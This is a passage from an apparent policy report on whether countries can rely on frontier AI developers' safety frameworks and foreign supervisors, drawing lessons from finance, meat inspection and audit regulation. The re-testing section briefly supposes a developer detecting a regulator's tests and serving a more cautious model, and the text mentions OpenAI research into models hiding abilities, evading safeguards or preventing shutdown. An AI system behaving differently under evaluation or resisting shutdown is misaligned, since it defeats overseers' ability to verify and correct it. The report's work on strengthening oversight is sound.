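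Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. The company decides whether either condition is met, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that rewriting the policy broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

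The same rewrite added public risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which the company grades itself. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it narrowed access to fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, but promised to disclose every redaction in the public version. Readers now get more information than in 2023, but the company promises less about what it will do with that information.

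An older episode shows how the company handles its own violations. Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from the policy's first year. For example, its latest evaluations were three days late, and some left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. The company concluded that the risk was minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that its teams would not have to rush. The longer interval may well have been sensible, and many companies would never have published the list. But Anthropic itself judged how much the missed deadline mattered and set the next one.

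OpenAI made the main revision to its safety framework in April 2025. It had previously said that it would not release any model above "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that the new version dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and kept "high" and "critical". The new version also added research into whether models can hide their abilities, evade safeguards or prevent a shutdown. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later.

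The Decoder reported that OpenAI can also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not rise. Both companies' policies therefore depend partly on how careful their competitors are, which a host country has little chance of predicting.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework again in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day as that article, disclosed early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level,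 the first model OpenAI had placed there.

The framework seems to have partly worked, because OpenAI announced the result and strengthened its safeguards before release. But in the same weeks, the company was both revising its rules and deciding how they applied to its most capable hacking model. A foreign regulator that had approved the April 2025 version would have had to ask which version governed the release.

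### Which promises can a regulator enforce?

Kodama and Chen point out that SB 53 binds a developer to its published framework, including the security practices it describes. The binding document may not be the developer's best-known one, which makes it harder for a foreign reader to identify.

Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary safety policy". In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law. A regulator in Nairobi who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework could easily mistake a voluntary promise for an enforceable one.

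Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. This is probably right about publishing frameworks and test results. But the promise to pause was in the voluntary policy, and Anthropic replaced it less than eight weeks after the law took effect, doing so openly and explaining its reasons. A false statement in a voluntary policy could still break SB 53's ban on misleading claims or the FTC's rules on deception, but openly changing a promise is not the same as making a false statement.

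Even a binding safety framework binds a company only until the company changes it. Suppose Tern's framework bars it from releasing a model that scores above 50 on a test of hacking ability, and its new model scores 60. Tern could raise the limit to 70 on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. SB 53 would give it 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. California could ask whether Tern had misled anyone, but the statute does not require Tern to get the state's approval for the new limit.

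The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the Code commits to:

- define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached;
- justify why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and proceed with a model only if they are;
- keep the framework at least as good as the state of the art, and explain every update in a log;
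- assess at least once a year whether the framework is adequate, and record any failures to follow it;
- give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework and each update within five business days of confirming them.

The Code also affects which risks a company covers. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes it, although the company had stopped treating it as a critical risk in its voluntary policy a year earlier. For a host country worried about manipulation before an election, the framework is therefore more useful than the voluntary policy.

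Signatories still choose how much risk is acceptable, and the Code lets them update their frameworks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore seems too optimistic when it argues that having to choose in advance stops them from loosening the limit when a release is near. Tern would have to log and defend its change from 50 to 70, and the AI Office could reject its reasoning, but the Code does not require the office's approval first. The office may also have only about a week to read the framework before launch, because a company need only confirm it two weeks before putting the model on the market and can then take five business days to share it.

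Other host countries benefit less from these duties. Signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only under limited conditions, so Kenya or Brazil may never see what the AI Office sees. They may still get a safer model, because CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate versions for different countries.

All of this depends on the developer's declarations being accurate, which was the concern of the November open letter that Uuk summarises. The developer reports how much computing power it used, which helps decide whether the strictest duties apply. It also runs many of the tests that show which risk level the model has reached, and so which safeguards it needs. An error in the reported computing power or the test results could let a dangerous model through, even if the company followed its framework perfectly.

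Besides verification, the letter asks the EU to be ready to fine developers and remove models from the market. Verification should come first, because under Safe Harbor the authorities failed for years to check whether companies were on a public list, and checking a safety test for biological weapons risks is far harder.

### The developers' case for flexible policies

Developers have good reasons not to want every detail fixed in law. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, specified how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities and how large a safety buffer to leave. The company dropped both figures in 2024, because testing methods can become outdated and nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be. It also found that testing every three months pushed its teams to test often rather than well. If a regulator had copied the 2023 policy into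 law, these problems would have been harder to fix.

Anthropic defends the February rewrite by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. This could be true, but the company admits that the situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. Each developer can also make the same argument about the others, which leaves a host country with only conditional promises.

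Flexibility can also let a company be more cautious than the law requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Few legislatures could have acted as fast. But a host country that welcomed the pause has no obvious way to stop the company from ending it.

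Anthropic does not argue that company policies should replace law. Its policy suggests that third parties should probably decide whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough, and that countries should harmonise their standards of evidence. Amodei wants legislation on risk assessment, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

Most of the developers' case concerns methods, such as which tests to run and how often. It gives much less reason to let a company alone decide when outsiders may check its work, or to let it weaken a promise without warning. Binding corporate rules handle such changes reasonably well, because a corporate group can change its policy but has to tell the regulator.

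### What would make a policy reliable enough?

A host could write these conditions into its AI law or, if it has no such law, put some of them in a contract. For example, a health ministry that buys access to a model could attach a particular version of the developer's policy to the contract and require notice before any change. The contract would protect only the ministry's own use, but a court could enforce it.

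| What a host should look for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A law binds the developer to the exact document the host has read | California's law binds developers to their published frameworks, which may be separate from their better-known policies |
| An authority can check the developer's claims and impose a penalty large enough to matter | The EU has the powers but limited capacity to verify; California's maximum is small for the largest developers |
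| A company within the host's reach accepts liability for the whole group | The EU AI Act requires most foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU, but accepting the group's liability is not among its listed tasks |
| The policy sets limits before testing, for harms that matter to the host and in the languages its people use | The Code requires limits for four kinds of severe risk, but developers choose them |
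| The host hears about a weaker version before it takes effect, and the old version still governs models already in testing | California allows 30 days after a change; the Code allows five business days after a company confirms one |
| Someone other than the developer decides when an outside review takes place, and the host can read the full findings | The Code requires outside evaluation of many new models; Anthropic largely decides when a full review of its risk reports is compulsory |
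| The developer promptly tells the host when it breaks the policy | Anthropic generally reports departures from its stated safeguards in its next risk report, up to six months later |
| The developer cannot drop its commitments for a model that people in the host country still use | Companies can replace their voluntary policies at any time |

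## What monitoring did reliance require?

Even if a law binds a developer to its safety policy, a host country has to check whether the developer follows it. Financial and food regulators had the same problem after they accepted a foreign regime. They kept collecting reports, requesting records and inspecting, and some found that firms or foreign inspectors had been failing for years.

### What London's dealers still owe American regulators

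London's swap dealers can follow British capital rules under the 2024 order, but the CFTC can still ask them for more information at any time. They must also send it the following without being asked:

| What the CFTC receives | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Balance sheet, profit and loss, capital ratios and a report on margin | 35 days after the end of each month |
| Audited annual accounts | The day the dealer files them in Britain, or the British deadline if that is earlier |
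| Notice that the PRA has found the dealer in breach of its capital or reporting rules | 24 hours |
| Notice that the PRA has ordered the dealer to hold more capital or restrict its business | 24 hours |
| Notice that the dealer's safest capital has fallen below $20 million | 24 hours |
| Notice that the dealer has not kept its financial books up to date | 24 hours |
| Notice that the dealer or its trading partners have failed to post large amounts of margin | 24 hours |
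| Notice that the dealer's spare capital has fallen by 30 percent or more since its last report | Two business days |
| Notice of material changes, proposed or final, to the British rules or the PRA's supervision | None stated |

The notice about spare capital gives the CFTC an early warning. Suppose a dealer needs $1 billion of capital and has $1.5 billion. If its spare capital drops from $500 million to $350 million, it must report the drop, even though it still satisfies every British rule by a wide margin. A similar duty for AI might require a developer to tell a host when a model's score on a hacking test nears a danger threshold.

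The dealers or their representatives have to report changes in British law, even though the PRA would know about them first. The duty covers proposed changes, so the CFTC should have time to reconsider its decision before a weaker rule takes effect. A host that relied on California's SB 53 would want the same notice of any bill in Congress to override that law.

The SEC puts more weight on access. A rule published by the SEC (2020) requires every foreign dealer to certify that it can open its books and premises to American inspectors, backed by a legal opinion like the one required of the Swiss banks. A dealer that cannot yet certify this can register conditionally if it identifies what would have to change, such as a new agreement between the two governments. If nothing had changed 24 months after the rule took effect for dealers, the SEC could start proceedings to refuse the dealer permanent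 registration.

If one firm breaks the conditions of the 2021 order on British dealers, the order remains in force for everyone else. The SEC can therefore punish that firm without deciding that British supervision has failed.

### The dealer that never did the calculation

The SEC first had to notice that a firm was breaking the conditions. MUFG Securities EMEA, a Japanese-owned dealer in London, registered with the SEC on 1 November 2021 and chose to meet many of the American rules by following British ones. One condition was that every quarter it calculate and record its net liquid assets, roughly the assets it could quickly turn into cash minus what it owed.

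In an order of 6 August 2025, the SEC (2025) found that the firm had failed to meet this and other conditions for nearly three years. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The lapse came to light because SEC staff who monitor dealers' financial reports asked the firm for its calculations for the previous two quarters. They made the request on 1 November 2023, exactly two years after the firm registered. Six weeks later the firm replied that it had not done any calculations since registering and had not known it had to. In January 2024 it sent a single spreadsheet, which overstated its net liquid assets by about 80 percent.

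By late July the SEC still had no other records, and it opened an enforcement investigation. Three weeks later the firm produced calculations for eleven quarter-ends. According to these, it had held enough liquid assets on every date.

The firm had also failed to send documents that the SEC should have been expecting. It never sent its 2021 audited accounts. Its 2022 accounts arrived more than 15 months late, and only after SEC staff asked for them. It had 15 days to pass on each compliance report its management received, but it sent all the 2022 reports in one batch in November 2023, when some were 21 months old.

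The firm's assurances were wrong too. In its applications to register, it stated that its lawyers had reviewed the SEC's conditions and that it had policies and controls to meet them. Staff in each part of the business had told the chief compliance officer orally that they had written the necessary policies, but nobody had checked. In October 2022 the firm's internal auditors concluded that its system for reporting to regulators needed "significant improvement". The firm left this out of the compliance report it sent the SEC the following March. A report from late November 2023, four weeks after the SEC's first request, still stated that the firm had identified no material failures that year.

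The SEC let a dealer use the British rules on capital records and financial reports only if it also qualified to use the British capital rules. The firm failed the capital condition when it missed the quarterly calculation, so it had to obey the American rules on all of these subjects directly, and it had not been doing that either.

The SEC fined the firm $9.8 million, about 0.5 percent of its revenue since registering or nearly 4 percent of its net income. The firm also agreed to complete a review of its compliance programme with a consultant and certify the result. It kept the right to use British rules. Three weeks after the order, MUFG Securities EMEA again chose them for every category on the form, including capital, in its *Amended Notice of Reliance on Substituted Compliance* (2025).

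The SEC's right to see the records was useful in this case, since one request uncovered years of failures. But the SEC was slow to use that right. The order does not explain why staff waited until November 2023, but they could have noticed much earlier that a set of annual accounts had not arrived.

British regulators supervised the firm throughout, but British law did not require the firm to monitor its own compliance with the SEC's extra conditions, so the regulators had little reason to check it. A host that adds conditions to a foreign regime probably has to check compliance with them itself. If Brazil accepted Tern's safety report on condition that Tern also tested its model in Portuguese, the safety agency in country A would have no particular reason to check the Portuguese tests.

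### The investigation London did not hear about

Britain's PRA had already fined the same group for keeping a regulator uninformed. The fines, in February 2017, were £17.85 million for the group's main bank, then called the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, and £8.925 million for MUFG Securities EMEA, both after a 30 percent discount for settling early.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2017) traces the case to New York, where in 2013 the bank paid the state's financial regulator $250 million for handling payments that breached American sanctions. The settlement relied on a review of past payments that the bank had commissioned from the consultancy PwC. The regulator later concluded that PwC, under pressure from the bank's executives, had removed evidence from its report suggesting that the bank had written instructions for staff to delete information about where payments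 came from. PwC paid $25 million, and in November 2014 the bank paid another $315 million.

The bank told its Japanese and American regulators about the risk of further action in New York but did not tell the PRA. The London dealer's chairman, who had worked for the bank, was among those facing restrictions. The dealer met the PRA on 21 October 2014 to discuss who would succeed him, but did not mention the matter. New York published the settlement at about 4:12 p.m. London time on 18 November, and the PRA heard from the firms at 5 p.m.

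The bank had one fairly good reason to be careful. New York law barred it from disclosing confidential supervisory information to anyone, including other regulators, without the state's consent. The bank could have asked for a waiver, but it seems to have regarded these restrictions as especially strict. The PRA fined the bank anyway, partly because it had no proper system for considering its obligations to British regulators.

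In this case Britain was the host and Japan the home country, and the Japanese regulator's knowledge did not help the PRA. A host that relies on foreign oversight of an AI developer could learn about a serious investigation in another country from a press release. It should therefore require the developer to report serious investigations in other countries, and settle in advance with the most important authorities whether their confidentiality rules allow this.

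Outside reviews of AI developers could also be altered, as PwC's report was, because even under the Illinois audit law the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

The PRA's fine against the dealer had been public for more than four years when the dealer gave the SEC assurances about its policies. A regulator that adjusted its checks to a firm's record might have asked for the first quarterly calculation in early 2022.

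### How America checks imported meat

American meat inspectors match their checks to past performance, but they grade countries instead of firms. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, allows imports only from countries whose inspection systems it has found equivalent to its own. From 1967 to 1988 the department stationed officials in eight foreign countries. In 2009 FSIS replaced yearly audits of every country with the present system, which a notice in the Federal Register (2013) describes.

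1. **Documents.** At least once a year, each country updates a long questionnaire about its laws, inspectors and laboratories, and explains what it did about any bad shipments.
2. **Audits.** FSIS officials visit government offices, slaughterhouses and laboratories. Countries that perform well get a visit every three years, average ones every two, and the weakest of those still allowed to export every year.
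3. **The border.** FSIS checks the certificate, condition and label of every shipment. It also picks some shipments at random for a closer look, which can include laboratory tests.

FSIS grades a country on its past audits and border results, and on wider questions such as how well it handles food emergencies. If a plant's meat fails inspection at the border, a computer system schedules more intensive inspection of the plant's later shipments. Repeated failures can lead to a special audit, and failures at several plants can put the whole country's market access at risk.

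FSIS explains that the border checks are meant to test the foreign inspection system more than the individual slaughterhouse. A rotten carcass shows that a plant made a mistake and that a government inspector approved the carcass anyway.

Under FSIS's instructions to its staff, *Verifying the Ongoing Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems*, a country that does not supply enough information can also have its equivalence re-examined, even if nobody has found a problem with its meat. A similar rule would have helped the SEC when it did not receive MUFG's accounts.

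### What happened with Brazilian beef?

Events in Brazil tested this system in 2017. FSIS had audited the country in November 2015 and found that its inspection system was still equivalent, despite weaknesses in sanitation and other areas. But Brazil had not yet begun exporting raw beef to the United States, so the auditors could not judge how its inspectors would handle that trade.

In March 2017 a Brazilian investigation exposed bribery involving the country's meat inspectors. FSIS responded by closely examining every lot of Brazilian meat and testing all beef trimmings for salmonella and dangerous strains of *E. coli*.

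USDA's press release *Perdue* (2017) reports that by 22 June, FSIS had refused 11 percent of Brazilian fresh beef products, compared with 1 percent of shipments from the rest of the world. In total, it had turned away 106 lots of Brazilian beef, weighing about 1.9 million pounds. USDA suspended imports of fresh beef from Brazil that day.

The comparison may exaggerate how much worse Brazil was. FSIS was closely inspecting all Brazilian meat but only a sample from elsewhere, and inspectors usually find more problems when they look harder. But a gap this large is hard to explain by closer inspection alone, particularly as the refused beef contained abscesses, partly digested food and unidentified foreign material.

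FSIS auditors were in Brazil from 15 May to 2 June, while the border results were coming in. They visited nine of the 25 plants approved to export to the United States. FSIS's *Final Report of an Audit Conducted in Brazil* (2017) found that the Brazilian authority had no procedures for identifying conflicts of interest between inspectors and the plants where they worked. It also found that the authority did not verify that inspectors in the plants followed its instructions, and that the inspectors' checks after slaughter were inadequate to keep contaminated carcasses out.

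Border tests could not have revealed these weaknesses in supervision. But an audit every year or two could easily miss a sudden fall in quality, which the border tests caught within weeks. Brazil's own investigators discovered the bribery, which neither the audits nor the border tests had found, so a host can sometimes learn most from the home country's police or prosecutors.

From January 2015 to April 2017, FSIS rejected about 0.8 percent of the Brazilian beef it re-inspected, by weight. That figure includes canned and cooked beef, so it is not directly comparable with the 11 percent. Still, the difference suggests that a host that looks only at a country's average could miss serious trouble with one product.

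National Law Review's *OIG Critiques USDA FSIS Foreign Food Safety Protocols* reports that the USDA's inspector general found that FSIS had not consistently audited exporting countries on the schedule its policy required and had failed to act on earlier recommendations. FSIS objected to the wording of the inspector general's report, arguing that it does not oversee foreign food systems and only monitors whether they remain equivalent. That is a fair description of reliance, but it makes the missed audits look worse, because monitoring is the part of the work that FSIS kept.

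### The sliding scale for auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed in the United States. It has conducted inspections abroad since 2005, alone, in coordination with the home regulator, or jointly with it.

Under PCAOB Rule 4012, a foreign audit firm can ask the board to rely on inspections by the firm's home regulator. The rule's text in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule 3101* requires the board to decide "the degree, if any" of reliance before each inspection and to consider how independent and rigorous the home system is. According to Governance Intelligence's *PCAOB releases criteria to ease implementation of Rule 4012*, the more independent and rigorous the home regulator is, the more the board relies on it.

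Suppose two foreign regulators inspect audit firms every year. One has its own funding and staff who have never worked for the firms they inspect. The accounting profession pays for the other and appoints its leaders. The PCAOB could use much of the first regulator's work and concentrate on American rules, but might repeat most of the second regulator's work.

This seems better suited to AI than a single finding of equivalence, because the host decides again for each model how much to rely on the home authority. It could rely heavily on the authority's biological weapons tests for one model, then do more of the testing itself for the next if the authority had lost half its scientists. But the host would need enough skilled staff to take over testing at short notice.

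The scale also depends on access. By the end of 2012 the PCAOB had cooperative arrangements with 16 jurisdictions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections*. *PCAOB international inspections* gives a later count of 25, out of 53 foreign jurisdictions where the board had carried out inspections. In China and Hong Kong, restrictions could severely limit or prevent inspections or the transfer of audit files abroad. The board's workload was another difficulty. It extended the deadline for the first inspection of some foreign firms from 2009 to 2012, according to PCAOB's *Section 4. Inspections*.

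### How much would a host have to re-test?

A host country can re-test some of a developer's claims about an AI model, although the model does not pass through a port where officials could inspect it. Suppose Tern's safety report contains 200 claims, such as "the model refused 99 percent of requests for help with this kind of cyberattack". Country B could pick some of them at random and repeat the tests behind them.

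Call the share of claims that B re-tests *s*, and the number of false claims *k*. B has a chance of 1 − *s* of missing any particular false claim, so its chance of missing all of them is (1 − *s*)^*k*. Its chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If five claims are false and B re-tests 10 percent of the report, the chance that it re-tests at least one false claim is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. If it re-tests 25 percent, the chance rises to 76 percent.

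| False claims | B re-tests 10% | B re-tests 25% | B re-tests 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 76% | 97% |
| 20 | 88% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

A small sample will thus probably expose a report that is wrong in many places, but it could easily miss one false claim. If a claim is extremely important, such as the claim that a model cannot help make a biological weapon, B should re-test it every time and use the random sample for the rest. FSIS similarly directs more of its checks to riskier products, such as raw ground beef.

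The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Each claim has the same chance of selection, whatever happens to the others. If B instead picks exactly 20 of the 200 claims, the result hardly changes.
- A re-test always exposes a false claim. If it works only half the time, re-testing 25 percent of a report with five false claims gives B a 49 percent chance of catching one, down from 76 percent.
- A re-test never makes a true claim look false. In practice, results can vary between runs, so B would need to agree with Tern on how large a difference counts as a failure.
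- B tests the same model, with the same safeguards, that Tern described.
- Tern does not know which claims B will choose.

If Tern knows the sample in advance, it can make sure that those 50 claims are accurate and put all five false ones among the other 150. B then has no chance of catching any of them, although it is still re-testing a quarter of the report. Partial knowledge also helps Tern. If B has only ever tested in English, Tern can guess that nobody will check its claims about Portuguese.

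B should therefore make Tern sign the full report before B draws the sample. Even then, Tern might recognise B's tests as they arrive on its servers, and could give B's account a more cautious version of the model. B could make this harder by running some tests through ordinary customer accounts, but it still couldn't use such tests to check claims about internal deployment.

If B caught one false claim, it would not know how many others there were. It could follow FSIS's example and re-test everything until it knew whether the first failure was an isolated mistake. That would take far more staff than testing the original sample, and B would need those staff available before anything went wrong.

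## How have firms gamed the choice of supervisor?

Re-testing a developer's claims helps only if a competent authority has power over the developer. In finance, firms have escaped close supervision by changing a contract, a company's legal form or the place where they book their business. These changes can be legal, whereas companies that falsely claimed to belong to Safe Harbor broke that scheme's rules.

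### The swap guarantees that disappeared

A New York bank may guarantee the swaps its London subsidiary sells, promising to pay customers if the subsidiary can't. The subsidiary's losses can then fall on the parent in New York. The CFTC's *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement* (2013), which took effect that July, therefore treated foreign affiliates with an American guarantee more strictly than those without one.

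The difference mattered most for registration. A firm must register with the CFTC as a swap dealer once its dealing passes a threshold. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, a guaranteed affiliate had to count all its dealing towards that threshold, wherever its customers were. An affiliate without a guarantee generally counted only its swaps with Americans.

Suppose the threshold is $8 billion a year, and a London subsidiary sells $100 billion of swaps to European and Asian customers and $5 billion to Americans. With a guarantee, it counts all $105 billion and has to register. Without one, it counts only the $5 billion and doesn't have to register, even though its traders, swaps and customers may be the same.

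Better Markets' *Cross Border Guarantee Fact Sheet* (2014) describes how American banks moved some swaps out of the CFTC's reach. They deleted the word "guarantee" from their agreements with foreign affiliates, sometimes only for certain transactions, or set up new affiliates that never had a guarantee. This worked for swaps that these affiliates booked abroad with foreign customers. Better Markets argued that the risk had hardly moved, because a parent would probably rescue its affiliate even without a guarantee, as the 2008 crisis had shown.

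The fact sheet relied on "recent reports", so the practice had become public within about a year of the guidance. A regulator may find it hard to spot such a change in its own data, because a swap that falls outside the rules may also drop out of the records firms must send. The regulator then sees only that business has fallen.

In 2016 the CFTC proposed, but never adopted, a test that would have been harder to avoid. A foreign subsidiary whose results appeared in an American parent's consolidated accounts would have had to count all its dealing, with or without a guarantee. A bank can remove a guarantee quickly, but it normally has to give up control of a subsidiary to take it out of the group's accounts.

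The CFTC passed a different rule on 23 July 2020 by three votes to two, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CFTC Finalizes New Cross-Border Swap Rules, But How Much Has Changed?* (2020). FindKnowDo's summary of the rule, *Federal Register*, notes that an arrangement now counts as a guarantee only if the customer has "explicit recourse" to an American firm. A bank that had deleted its guarantees in 2014 could therefore continue to leave them out.

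The rule also created a category called the "significant risk subsidiary" for large foreign subsidiaries of large American companies. These must register at the same thresholds as an American firm, even without a guarantee. But *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert* explains that a subsidiary is outside the category if its home country has comparable capital and margin requirements, or if the Federal Reserve supervises its parent's whole group. The Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks, so their London subsidiaries are outside the category however many swaps they sell.

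This was probably a deliberate choice. If the Federal Reserve already watches a bank's total risk, the CFTC has less reason to worry that a London subsidiary will bring down its parent. But under the rule, the wording of a private contract still has much of the influence it had in 2013.

The banks could do this because the rule depended on a document they wrote themselves. No frontier developer is known to have copied them to avoid a safety rule, but one could. Suppose country B's AI law applies its strictest duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and counts each company's revenue separately. Tern could license its model to a new company, Fern, which would sign the contracts with B's hospitals. Tern would no longer be the provider, and Fern's revenue would be too low for the strict duties to apply. Tern's engineers would still train the model, set its safeguards and release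 every update.

The 2016 proposal suggests counting the whole group's revenue as a remedy. That would not be enough if Fern belonged to Tern's investors rather than to Tern. B would do better to impose the duties on whoever can change the model.

A developer can also stay outside a country's law by not offering a model there. Anthropic weakened the EU's position in this way when it held back Mythos, but the company was worried about cyberattacks and was not gaming the rules.

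### How AIG came to have a savings bank regulator

AIG was the world's largest insurance group, with about $1 trillion in assets before the financial crisis. In 1999 it got permission to open a small savings bank, known in the United States as a thrift. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency, supervised both thrifts and the companies that owned them, so it became the supervisor of AIG's parent company. In 2010 the thrift had $1.1 billion in assets, about 0.1% of the group's pre-crisis total.

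Digital Insurance's *AIG Bailout* reports that most non-banking companies did not want the Federal Reserve as their supervisor, so those that wanted to take deposits bought or opened a thrift. The agencies also had a financial reason to attract companies. An NPR report carried by LAist explains that American banks could choose their regulator and paid it for supervising them, and that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had worried about its income from the start because so many thrifts were failing.

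From January 2005, an EU directive required financial conglomerates operating in Europe to have worldwide supervision equivalent to the EU's. According to *September 2008*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) tried to persuade the Europeans that it could supervise AIG to that standard. The OTS wrote that it would "conduct continuous on-site reviews of AIG and its subsidiaries".

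The French bank regulator, which coordinated AIG's supervision in Europe, accepted the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) as equivalent on 17 January 2007. It had consulted France's insurance regulator and Britain's Financial Services Authority. The OTS's *OTS Receives EU Equivalency Designation for Supervision of AIG* (2007) quotes an OTS official who welcomed "a minimum of regulatory overlap".

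The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which reviewed the government's rescue of AIG, found that because of this decision, European regulators covered AIG's Financial Products unit only where its activities overlapped with the European business of its French subsidiary, Banque AIG. There was soon very little overlap. The unit, which did much of its business in London, sold credit default swaps, which work much like insurance against a borrower's failure to pay. By December 2005 it had $80 billion of obligations on swaps that depended heavily on American mortgages. AIG's parent company guaranteed all of these obligations.

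OTS regional director Finn (2010) told the panel in *Statement of Michael E. Finn* that the agency did look at the unit. The table combines his account with the inquiry's.

| When | What the OTS did about AIG |
|---|---|
| From 2004 | Reviewed several businesses, including Financial Products |
| March 2006 | Told AIG's board about weaknesses in the unit's stress tests, documentation and management of credit risk |
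| Early 2007 | Reviewed the unit again and recommended that it recheck its models as the mortgage market got worse |
| July 2007 | Made a limited review of the credit default swaps, judged the risk too small to measure and postponed a detailed review until 2008 |
| March 2008 | Lowered its rating of AIG's parent company |
| September 2008 | Began the detailed review ten days before AIG asked the Federal Reserve for a rescue |
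| October 2008 | Finished the review more than a month after AIG had failed |

A week after the July 2007 review, Goldman Sachs sent the unit its first demand for collateral on the swaps. The OTS examiner in charge told the inquiry that the agency had not known about the swaps in earlier years, although AIG described them in its annual reports. John Reich, the agency's former director, said that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" how much AIG owed on them.

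Finn argued that Congress had given the OTS its powers to protect thrifts, that Financial Products had never done business with AIG's thrift, and that the European decision gave the OTS no new powers over Financial Products. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission rejected this defence because the OTS had sought the European role and had examined the unit. Finn still seems partly right about the law. If so, the French decision looks worse, because an authority whose main legal purpose was to protect a tiny savings bank was a poor choice to supervise a trillion-dollar group for the whole of Europe.

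The inquiry concluded that AIG had engaged in "regulatory arbitrage" by building a large business in an unregulated product, putting much of it in London and selecting a weak federal regulator. AIG probably chose the OTS to avoid the Federal Reserve. It is unlikely to have done so to satisfy Europe, because it opened the thrift about five years before the directive took effect. The OTS later turned out to be useful in Europe as well.

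The Congressional Oversight Panel also thought it unlikely that the OTS or a better regulatory structure could have prevented risks that AIG's own managers did not understand. So the case is better evidence of how Europe judged the OTS than of what caused AIG's collapse.

AIG could come under the OTS because companies could choose their supervisor. Europe accepted that the OTS was formally responsible for the group without ensuring that it understood the riskiest part. An AI developer might do something similar by moving its headquarters. Suppose country C has an "AI safety authority" that has ten staff and enforces a law that is really about protecting children online. Tern could move its head office and board meetings to C, keep its laboratory in A, and tell B that a national safety authority supervises the whole company.

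A provider of general-purpose AI models gains nothing by settling in the EU member state with the weakest regulator, because a single AI Office supervises all such providers in the EU. New York's fees on developers do not recreate the OTS's incentives either, because a covered developer cannot take its fee to a different agency. Developers in California may one day be able to choose between state and federal rules on incident reports, but only if state officials first find the federal rule good enough.

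B could also ask C's authority a few questions that it should find easy, such as which of Tern's models is the most dangerous and when the authority's staff last tested that model. The French regulator could have asked the OTS how many credit default swaps AIG had sold.

### BCCI, the bank that nobody could see whole

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) opened its first London branch in 1972. The Bank of England closed it in the summer of 1991 after its auditors, Price Waterhouse, reported a huge fraud. It had operated in more than 60 countries. A minister set out its structure in a House of Commons debate recorded in Hansard (1992):

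| Part of the group | Legal home | Offices |
|---|---|---|
| BCCI SA | Luxembourg | 47 branches in 13 countries, including Britain |
| BCCI Overseas | Cayman Islands | 63 branches in 28 countries |
| Other subsidiaries and affiliates | Various | 255 offices in 28 countries |

BCCI did little business in Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands. According to The Independent, people in Abu Dhabi controlled the bank and executives ran it largely from London. Luxembourg's regulator was legally responsible for the company, even though its customers and managers were mostly elsewhere. The Bank of England was close to the managers but let Luxembourg lead the supervision.

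A dishonest bank can use such a structure to hide losses. Suppose the Luxembourg company has lent $100 million to a shipping firm that cannot repay it. The Cayman company lends $100 million to a shell company, which passes the money to the shipping firm. The shipping firm then uses it to repay the Luxembourg company. Luxembourg's regulator sees a borrower paying its debt, and the Cayman regulator sees an ordinary new loan. Only someone with both sets of books could see that the group had moved its loss from the Luxembourg company to the Cayman company.

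For most of BCCI's life, nobody had a view of the whole group. Price Waterhouse began auditing all of it only in the bank's final years. Regulators from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland formed a "college" in 1988 to coordinate their work, and others joined later, including Hong Kong's in 1989. The college helped, but none of its members became the supervisor of the whole bank.

The British government asked a senior judge, Lord Justice Bingham, to examine how British authorities had handled BCCI. According to the Chancellor's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1992), he concluded that the Bank of England had relied on Luxembourg for too long and had been slow to impose suitable supervision. He thought the most important lesson was that the law should forbid group structures that prevent supervisors from seeing the business clearly.

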